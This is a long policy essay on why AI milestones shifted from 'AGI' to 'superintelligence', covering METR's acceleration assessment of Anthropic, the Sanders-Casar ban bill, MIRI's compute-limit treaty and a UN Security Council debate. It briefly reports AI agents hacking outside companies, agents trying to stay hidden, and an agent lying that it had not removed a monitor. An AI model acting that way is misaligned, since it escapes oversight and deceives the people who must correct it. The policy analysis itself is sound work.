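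The job-cut figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, which took it from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The count leaves out cuts that companies made because of AI without saying so, and may include some that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway. American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month, so even an accurate count of this size would barely show up in the national figures.

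The contrast between rapid progress in AI and flat productivity isn't as strange as it looks. If AI makes one kind of work cheaper, the saving to the whole economy is roughly:

share of total costs × saving on that work

*State of AI* reports productivity gains of about 30% in software development and customer service at the companies that measured them. A 30% gain cuts the cost of each piece of work by about 23%. Suppose those two activities made up 4% of all costs and every company achieved the same gain. Total costs would fall by about 0.9%, or 0.3% a year if the change took three years. Economists would struggle to distinguish that from normal fluctuations.

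GDP also leaves out some benefits. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimated that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it. That is about half a percent of the American economy, far less than the effect of an industrial revolution.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* tracks revenue, the effect of AI that has clearly grown. Customers wouldn't keep paying on this scale for something useless to them, but revenue measures demand for AI better than it measures what AI has changed.

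This gap could plausibly have put people off milestones defined by impact. Somebody who judged AI by national statistics in the summer of 2026 would have concluded that little had happened, even though agents were breaking into outside companies in those same months. Altman was already treating ability and impact as separate in December 2024, when he played down how much AGI would change. But there is no testimony from researchers that they gave up "transformative AI" for this reason. The gap also may not last, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in under a year.

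### The AGI clause

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft made a lot of money depend on the definition of AGI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in return for access to OpenAI's technology. Goldman explains that one clause would restrict Microsoft's access to future technology if the board of OpenAI's nonprofit declared that the company had achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft by denying it for as long as possible.

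Leaked documents reportedly defined AGI in a more measurable way, as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Accountants could check this purely economic milestone, but profit depends on competition as well as on what a system can do. If three companies built equally capable AI and undercut each other's prices, all of them might fall short of $100 billion, while a mediocre system with a monopoly could reach it.

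By mid-2025 Microsoft was reportedly pressing OpenAI to remove the clause and had considered walking away from talks. The dispute seems to have affected research too. Goldman cites a Wired report that people at OpenAI had argued over whether to publish a paper on measuring AI progress, because the paper might complicate a later declaration of AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms in October 2025. OpenAI's board can no longer settle alone whether the company has achieved AGI, because an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration. Much less also depends on the declaration, because Microsoft keeps rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that he doesn't expect anyone to achieve AGI as the contract defined it any time soon, and that companies declaring it themselves would be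 "benchmark hacking". He may be right, but Microsoft had a financial interest worth billions of dollars in AGI not being declared.

This dispute gave OpenAI and Microsoft a good reason to be careful with "AGI", but it explains much less about anyone else. Anthropic, Meta and the Future of Life Institute had no such clause, and no known contract has depended on "transformative AI". OpenAI's leaders were also writing about superintelligence in May 2023, well before the dispute became public. At most, the clause made "AGI", already a vague term, also look like a legal manoeuvre.

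### AGI as something nearly finished

OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that day that the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Sanders announced his proposed ban on superintelligence the same day, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. If AGI has arrived or is about to, it no longer works as a distant goal for a company or as a limit for a politician to defend, and both need a word for whatever comes next.

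Brockman spoke too late to have caused the change, but Altman had done the same thing in January 2025, when he declared his confidence about AGI and the new aim of superintelligence together. This is very direct evidence of a motive. Daniela Amodei's complaint that "AGI" is outdated is also consistent with that motive.

Brockman's remark also shows how far "AGI" has drifted from the best-known economic definition, the one in OpenAI's own charter. Astra is nowhere near that standard unless it does several times better on the Remote Labor Index than Fable 5 did. Brockman was presumably thinking of what Astra can do at its best, in mathematics or programming, rather than its share of the economy's work.

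Altman declared the new aim seven months before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Meta had also named its superintelligence lab before the release. These dates count against the opposite explanation, which many people gave, that the retreat happened because AGI had turned out to be far off. Goldman points to the disappointment of people who expected GPT-5 to be a breakthrough, and describes growing doubt about the pace of progress. Gizmodo went further and argued that companies were dropping the word "AGI" because language models could not reach the goal. This explanation may be partly right about the mood of that summer, but a company that had lost confidence in reaching AGI would be unlikely to promise something harder. The mathematical results of 2026 have also made Gizmodo's view of language models look dated.

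Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute suspected a different motive, telling Goldman that playing down AGI was a way to avoid regulation and that it was smarter for companies to "talk about AGI in private with their investors". This could explain why executives stopped saying "AGI", but it is a weaker explanation for why several of them started saying "superintelligence", which alarms regulators more. The grander word's commercial appeal may be part of the reason. Campaigners adopted the word because they needed a clear target.

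### A threshold based on acceleration

Impact-defined milestones have survived in at least one important place, the AI companies themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One of the two ways to meet it is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which resembles Karnofsky's jobs test applied to a single employer.

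The other depends on how fast AI is improving. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. It compares the pace with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI, and with the progress it would expect now without that help. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

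Cotra's old test and Anthropic's both define a milestone by what AI changes. Cotra's test for transformative AI was whether AI would make the world economy grow ten times faster, while Anthropic's is whether AI makes AI improve twice as fast. Anthropic's test concerns one activity at one company, so it can give a result long before Cotra's can.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure how much AI development is accelerating. A small team spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power and staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's main conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with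 as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years up to October 2025.

METR based the public part of its estimate on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure fell to 1.4 when models from other developers were included. METR suggested that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

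METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025. It found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

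Outsiders have to take a good deal of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so messier work may have sped up less. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data from Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for that view.

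In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, argues that a doubling means far more than it seems to. She treats an AI's overall ability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. If better algorithms used to supply a share f of the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling the total pace requires algorithms to improve faster by a factor of:

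(1 + f) / f

This is 3 when f is one half and 2.5 when f is two thirds, the range Cotra considers reasonable. She widens it to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Improving algorithms also takes experiments, which need computers as well as researchers' time. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so the researchers' effective labour has to increase 4 to 9 times to speed up progress 2 to 3 times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, so she puts the increase now needed at perhaps 10 times.

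Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the simple model. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. That is weak support, because METR (2026) had itself warned in May, when reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. In the same review, METR complained that the company had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all of it. A test of pace can detect that earlier speed-up, unlike a test of whether AI could replace the whole staff.

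Whether Anthropic had already crossed its threshold was a close call. In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration below a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. By METR's calculation, figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. Even so, Zinner writes, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold at that point.

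On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. The statements are consistent because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the research.

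By counting expected effects, Anthropic avoids waiting for late data but loses much of the advantage of measuring them. An outside evaluator can check a doubling that has already happened, but not a forecast when the company hasn't said which models it has in mind, how much faster it expects them to make its research, or when. Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic's policy is to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for threats from both people and AI systems. The policy also contains stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to alone.

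The threshold mixes the two kinds of milestone because it concerns an effect on research that Anthropic and METR detect mostly through tests of ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Even people who track the effect on research care about it mainly because of what it could lead to. Cotra warns in her subtitle that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

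### How well the evidence supports each explanation

The best-supported explanation is that AGI came to seem close, so people turned to the next stage, superintelligence. Altman announced this shift at about the time it happened, and Brockman's remark fits the explanation. It explains the change in the companies' language better than the change among researchers, who had preferred "transformative AI" to both "AGI" and "superintelligence".

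The next explanation is the gap between AI's abilities and its measured effect. This gap is far better documented than the other explanations, and it is consistent with both changes. But hardly anyone except Altman has cited it as a reason for changing their language, and the Remote Labor Index appeared only after several companies had already changed theirs.

The delay before AI's effects appear is a sound reason to prefer another kind of milestone, and Anthropic's policy accounts for it by counting expected effects. But the delay is a weaker explanation for why impact-defined milestones lost ground, because researchers already knew about it when they adopted "transformative AI". Shorter timelines would also have to have made the delay matter more, which is plausible but nobody has tested.

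The contract dispute is the least supported explanation. It involved a great deal of money but only two companies, and one of them had begun talking about superintelligence long before they renegotiated.

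## Whether superintelligence can be defined well enough to prohibit

A company can aim for superintelligence without saying exactly what it is, and the October 2025 statement could leave the details open because it was not binding. A law that sends people to prison for building superintelligence has to be more precise, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if people can't tell what it forbids. Officials would also have to recognise the forbidden system before it exists, because prosecuting its builders afterwards would be impossible if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence would kill everyone.

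The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, mostly describes what a forbidden system could do. A draft treaty by researchers at MIRI mostly limits the chips, computation and new research that developers need to build one.

### What the bill would ban

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines artificial superintelligence as any system that either outperforms people at most kinds of cognitive work or could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it. The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", but that wouldn't affect the bill's scope because the bill supplies its own definition.

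The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says the bill lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of these traits, even for a company's internal use.

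A separate pause would cover advanced AI, meaning systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing anything to the public. The department would also monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that was built.

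Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar say is similar to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what they call the "corporate death penalty", a court order to dissolve.

Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. One argument for covering recklessness is that nobody can be sure in advance what a training run will produce, so a law that required intent would let a developer take the risk and then claim not to have expected the result. But recklessness normally means knowingly taking a serious risk, and a jury could struggle to decide how serious the risk was when experts disagree about it so widely.

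### Supporters, critics and prospects

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who saw superintelligence as a gamble that might end very well or very badly and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Speaking for himself, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz said he thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

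The sponsors present the pause as a way to hold companies to their own promises. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour these commitments.

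The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Under his bill, the new department would work with the State Department towards such an agreement, but the pause would not depend on reaching one.

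The bill had long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. In November, Casar was already planning a narrower one. He told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republicans. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it, according to Reason. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers have backed a similar ban, which their government called the wrong approach.

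### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

The definition seems to have changed in the three weeks between the announcement and the bill. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Their press release of the same day described systems that "surpass human intelligence". Stan, Roll Call and Fortune all describe the definition in the 23 September bill as requiring a system to beat or exceed human performance.

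Dropping "match" makes a large difference. The September summary would have banned the millions of AI office workers described at the start of this reference, because each is about as good as an average employee and so matches people across a broad range of tasks. The later definition would not ban them unless together they could disempower humanity, since they don't exceed people. Karnofsky's argument is about AIs very much like these, so a legislator who found it convincing would prefer the earlier wording.

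The earlier wording is closer to the usual meaning of AGI than to that of superintelligence. The later wording is nearer to the standard definition of superintelligence but much easier to meet, because it covers only most fields and doesn't require a wide margin over humans.

### Whether today's models would be illegal

The strongest models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, probably meet the summary's definition. Language models can translate, write software and solve difficult diagnostic puzzles better than doctors, and they have proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. Most people would call that a broad range of tasks. On the day Sanders and Casar published the summary, OpenAI's president said that Astra might qualify as AGI, which under the summary's wording would have come close to admitting that the company had built something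 the summary would prohibit.

Whether a model counts as superintelligent under the 23 September definition depends on which humans a court compares it with. A frontier model would probably beat an average adult with no special training at most written tasks, but it would do much worse against professionals. On the Remote Labor Index, Anthropic's Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of paid projects. A newer model would have to more than triple that score to reach half, and on some of those projects it would only match the professional.

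The result also depends on how the court counted tasks. Translating from French to German could count as its own task or as part of a single task called translation. Someone who divided written work into many tasks and physical planning into only a few could classify almost any language model as superhuman at "most" tasks, and someone who did the reverse could conclude that the same model was not.

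No model has shown that it could disempower humanity, and OpenAI's agents failed to stay hidden even when they worked together. But it would be very hard to prove that a more capable model couldn't do it. Nobody could allow the only conclusive test to succeed, so evaluators would have to test parts of the task, such as hacking or designing weapons, and judge whether those abilities together would be enough. The 3 September summary set a lower standard by including systems able to disempower humanity by "undermining the U.S. government", which a system good enough at hacking might do without threatening humanity as a whole.

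The bill's list of precursors is less ambiguous. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said current models could get round restrictions "to hack into computers" and "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason points out that both abilities are on the list and concludes that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier developers make today.

That conclusion seems right, although one step in Reason's argument is disputable. Reason says that the acceleration must be great but any automation of AI research would count. The sponsors could reply that automating the process means automating all of it, and METR found that AI still needed human help with the most important parts of training. But AI has also contributed most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, which many people would call a great acceleration. The summer's break-ins also leave little doubt that the models can hack.

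*Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a blog post by the software developer Ganglani (2026), argues by contrast that no present model meets the bill's definition of superintelligence, so the bill bans "a destination". He may be right if a court read the definition strictly, but a single precursor is enough to make a system illegal. He worries about the precursors too, because software that automatically tunes a model's settings is already a weak form of self-improvement.

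A ban on systems that can deceive humans could go further still. In October an OpenAI agent falsely told a user that it had not removed a monitor, and much older chatbots can bluff in a game. If the bill covers any capacity to deceive, it would outlaw nearly every chatbot on sale. Since it also bans possession, a hospital running a downloaded model might be breaking the law. Casar probably doesn't want this, since he said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

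The new department would supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, so the sponsors may expect companies to repair illegal models rather than destroy them. Repair could work better for some abilities than for others. A developer can leave much of the research on dangerous pathogens out of a model's training, but finding a security hole takes the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. A model that could no longer find security holes would be worse at programming and no use to defenders.

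Legislators could add numerical thresholds to the list, for instance by banning systems that double the pace of AI research. METR's investigation of Anthropic shows how hard it would be to prove a violation in court, because reasonable analyses put the speed-up anywhere from slight to well over double. A defendant would only have to persuade a jury that one of the lower figures might be correct.

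A loose definition does less damage when the consequences of falling under it are mild. Senator Josh Hawley's earlier bill, which has been in committee since September 2025, would set up a programme to test advanced AI. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the programme would have to assess systems that can operate alone for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. If officials included a harmless system by mistake, its developer would face an unnecessary test under Hawley's bill but could go to prison under the Sanders and Casar bill.

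### A treaty that limits inputs

Aaron Scher and his colleagues at MIRI avoid most of these arguments in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but their inspectors would never have to decide whether a system fits that description. A coalition led by the United States and China would instead enforce limits on how developers make AI:

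- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Anyone training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, accept monitoring and use only approved methods.
- Training below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.
- Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total power, outside monitored sites. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
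- Researchers could not work on making general AI more capable, or on anything that would help people evade the other rules. There would be exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

A company can check before starting a run whether it would exceed a limit like this, by multiplying the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. Suppose an H100 manages 10^15 useful operations per second, about half of its rated speed for low-precision arithmetic. Sixteen of them would perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year. They would reach the monitoring threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the level that is banned. Breaking the main limit quickly would therefore require far more chips than the treaty would let anyone keep in private.

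Inspectors would trace existing chips much as in Plan A, with help from whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They would then check whether the owners were training new models or running old ones. People could keep using existing models. If a country cheated, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is so low that it would have banned models that have already been released. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Neither is large enough to fall under the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill. Hawley's bill sets its threshold for advanced AI at 10^26 FLOP, according to the bill tracker CongressDocket, though the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition for Congress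 to approve. Cotra's 2020 median estimates for a transformative model started at about 10^31 FLOP, ten million times the treaty's limit.

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They set the limit low because they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. That is reasonable if the danger is extinction. Someone who puts the risk much lower would see the treaty as giving up a great deal of useful AI to avoid a danger that might begin only when training reaches a million times the limit.

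### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

The larger problem is that the same amount of computation keeps producing better models. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, then after t years a training run of C operations is worth, in today's terms:

C × g^t

Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that g is about 3, but it could be higher now. A g of 6 would mean progress about 1.6 times as fast as the historical trend, which is plausible given that METR thinks one leading developer has roughly doubled its overall pace. At that rate, two years from now a training run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP today.

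| Time from now | What 10^24 FLOP is worth if g is 3 | What 10^24 FLOP is worth if g is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 5 years | 2.4 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^27 |

A fixed limit on computation therefore allows more capable systems each year. To hold ability steady, the coalition would have to divide the limit by g every year. If g is 6, the limit would fall to 10^22, the level where monitoring now begins, in a little over two and a half years. If g is 3, it would take just over four years.

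The limit on private chips would weaken too. Training a model like DeepSeek-R1 on 16 H100s would now take about eight years. After two years of threefold annual gains it would take less than 11 months, and after two years of sixfold annual gains, 80 days. Inspectors would then have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

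These figures rest on the assumption that an improvement works equally well at every scale, but some methods help large models much more than small ones. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could make the limit far too generous before anyone had time to lower it.

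The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill has the same weakness, since a developer could stay just below 10^25 operations and still produce a better model every year. The list of precursors would catch some of those models, which is a good reason to test ability as well as limit computation. Adding a minimum cost makes the problem worse. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. As chips became cheaper, increasingly large models would have cost less than $100 million and fallen outside the bill.

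### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues address the efficiency problem mainly by proposing limits on research. They recognise that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that AI improves through both computing power and algorithms, so if only one were limited, progress would continue through the other. If the restrictions worked, g would fall towards 1. If g fell from 6 to 1.5, for example, 10^24 FLOP would after five years be worth about 7.6 × 10^24 in today's terms, about a thousandth of what it would be worth if g stayed at 6.

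The coalition could also lower its thresholds later. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in an approved training run, they would have evidence of illegal research.

This is a serious answer, but it is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a better algorithm can fit in an email, while a data centre needs a building and a great deal of electricity. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But AI models now help with much of the research, and the treaty would let existing models keep running.

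Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem. They wanted the treaty to take effect before anyone built AI that could automate AI research, because after that governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would be more invasive. In 2025 they thought their plan would be enough "if implemented today". METR's findings a year later suggest that this condition is becoming harder to meet, though AI has not yet automated the whole research process.

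The research limits also raise the original problem of definition again, because somebody would have to decide which research leads towards superintelligence. A method that makes it cheaper to train a model on medical scans might also make it cheaper to train a general model, and the researcher might not know this. The draft exempts specialised applications, but a regulator would still have to judge each case.

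The treaty would give governments considerable power over researchers, and Scher and colleagues concede that authorities could abuse it. They reply that a controllable superintelligence would be worse, because it might leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. This reply is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but other readers would be accepting the monitoring now to avoid a concentration of power that might never happen.

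### What a regulator can test in advance

| Test | Earliest time to apply it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and chips | Before training | The limit has to fall as algorithms improve |
| Precursor traits in the previous model | Before training the next one | Current models already have several of them |
| Better than people at most tasks | During training | Nobody has agreed on the tasks or the people |
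| Able to disempower humanity | During training, and only in part | A conclusive test would be a catastrophe |
| Effect on research or the economy | After people have used the system | The result may come too late |

Of these, only the limits on inputs apply directly to a system that doesn't exist yet. An inspector can count the chips and calculate the size of a planned run without knowing what the model will be able to do. Nuclear inspectors measure enriched uranium for a similar reason. But unlike the uranium needed for a bomb, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two thirds every year, so a limit on computation needs to be revised far more often.

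Tests of ability can help regulators before a model is trained if they apply the tests to the previous model. If one model can do most of the work of AI research, that is a good reason to be careful about training its successor. This sensible idea is behind the list of precursors, and Anthropic applied it when it announced that it had met its threshold on the basis of models it hadn't yet built. But this approach requires a forecast, and people who disagree about the forecast will disagree about whether the next model should be legal.

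The charters in the Sanders and Casar bill would probably handle that disagreement better than its ban. A regulator can refuse permission if a company hasn't shown that its next model will be safe, or demand more tests if the evidence is unclear, while a jury can only convict or acquit. If Congress made it a crime to train a model above a published size without a charter, a developer would know before starting whether it was breaking the law. The developer would find it much harder to know whether a planned model had a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence.

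## What governments did with the idea

Six months before he and Casar introduced their ban on superintelligence, Sanders proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The bill mentions superintelligence only in its findings, the opening section that gives reasons for the bill but doesn't prohibit anything.

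By December American officials had put the word "superintelligence" in the names of a bill, an executive order, a task force and an agreement with AI companies. If replacing it with "AI" would change nothing else about a measure, they took up the word without the idea. Officials also did the opposite, acting on fears about superintelligence while talking only about "AI".

### The data-centre moratorium

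The findings in Sanders's March bill list ten warnings about AI, mostly from company heads. Six are about jobs, including Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity appears just before a finding on the electricity use of a data centre Meta is building in Louisiana. The findings also list six calls for regulation or a pause. Two of these mention superintelligence: a passage from OpenAI's 2023 governance proposals, which the bill attributes to Altman, and the October 2025 statement.

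The bill's actual rules concern buildings. A site would count as an AI data centre if it developed or ran AI models at scale, or if it could draw more than 20 megawatts and had the high-powered or liquid-cooled racks that AI chips often need. Companies could not build or upgrade such sites until Congress had done all of the following:

- required federal approval of AI products before their release;
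- acted to prevent job losses from AI and to share the industry's wealth with the public;
- ensured that new data centres would not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or take subsidies, and that local communities could refuse them;
- expressly ended the moratorium.

The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. This would cut off China and any American allies that had not passed such laws.

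The moratorium would be a fairly weak barrier to superintelligence. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centres, and better algorithms would let them get more from the same chips each year. Products would need federal approval before release, but a company might build a superintelligence for its own use without it. The September bill closes that gap by covering internal use.

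The March bill would do the same things without its two findings on superintelligence. It is closer to the older habit of judging AI by its effects. One of its findings quotes Hassabis's prediction of a revolution ten times bigger and ten times faster than the industrial revolution, which easily meets Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI.

### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar introduced their ban, the UN Security Council discussed frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France held the presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. France argued that AI was a matter for the Council, which deals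 with international peace and security, because it gives people easier access to knowledge they can use for cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, addressed the Council. Amodei said poorly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes them as pleading with the UN to regulate the technology they were designing.

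Amodei's and Altman's requests were milder than their warnings. Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for dealing with loss of control and misuse. Altman said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and called for democratic control and cooperation between rival countries (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Both wanted to prevent any one company or country from holding all the power.

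None of these requests would forbid superintelligence or cap what a model can do. They are much weaker than the inspections and the limit on capability growth that Altman and his colleagues proposed in 2023. A common testing standard is much easier for governments to accept, but a company that passed the tests could keep building more capable models.

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, took the executives at their word. He told the Council that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster", and promised to put control of AI at the centre of the G20's discussions when Britain leads the group in 2027. He wanted a single set of global safety standards. Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, add that he wanted AI companies to be more transparent and thought that people would get AI's enormous benefits only with regulation.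 His government still opposes a ban on superintelligence. That is compatible with wanting safety standards, because companies that meet the standards can keep building.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took nearly the opposite position. He said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create a new global structure to constrain it. He warned that dialogue between countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and offered American allies a share of the technology's benefits. He didn't deny that AI could be dangerous, and he described American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and prosecuting harmful uses, but he opposed letting an international body decide how to handle the dangers.

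### China, Russia and Europe

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked countries to give development and safety equal weight. He warned against forming technological cliques and against unnamed major powers that sought "digital hegemony". He wanted countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and run. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes a split in which the United States rejected international controls and China called for shared global governance.

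China's position is therefore more favourable to international rules than America's, but it might not lead to a limit on superintelligence. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them or inspect every computer that runs them. Plan A and MIRI's draft treaty both depend on knowing where the important computing takes place, so they become harder to enforce as open models improve. Russia's representative, Alexander Lepkin, agreed that people must keep control of AI, but thought that each country should choose its own controls and that any international talks should work by consensus. That requirement would let any one country block a ban.

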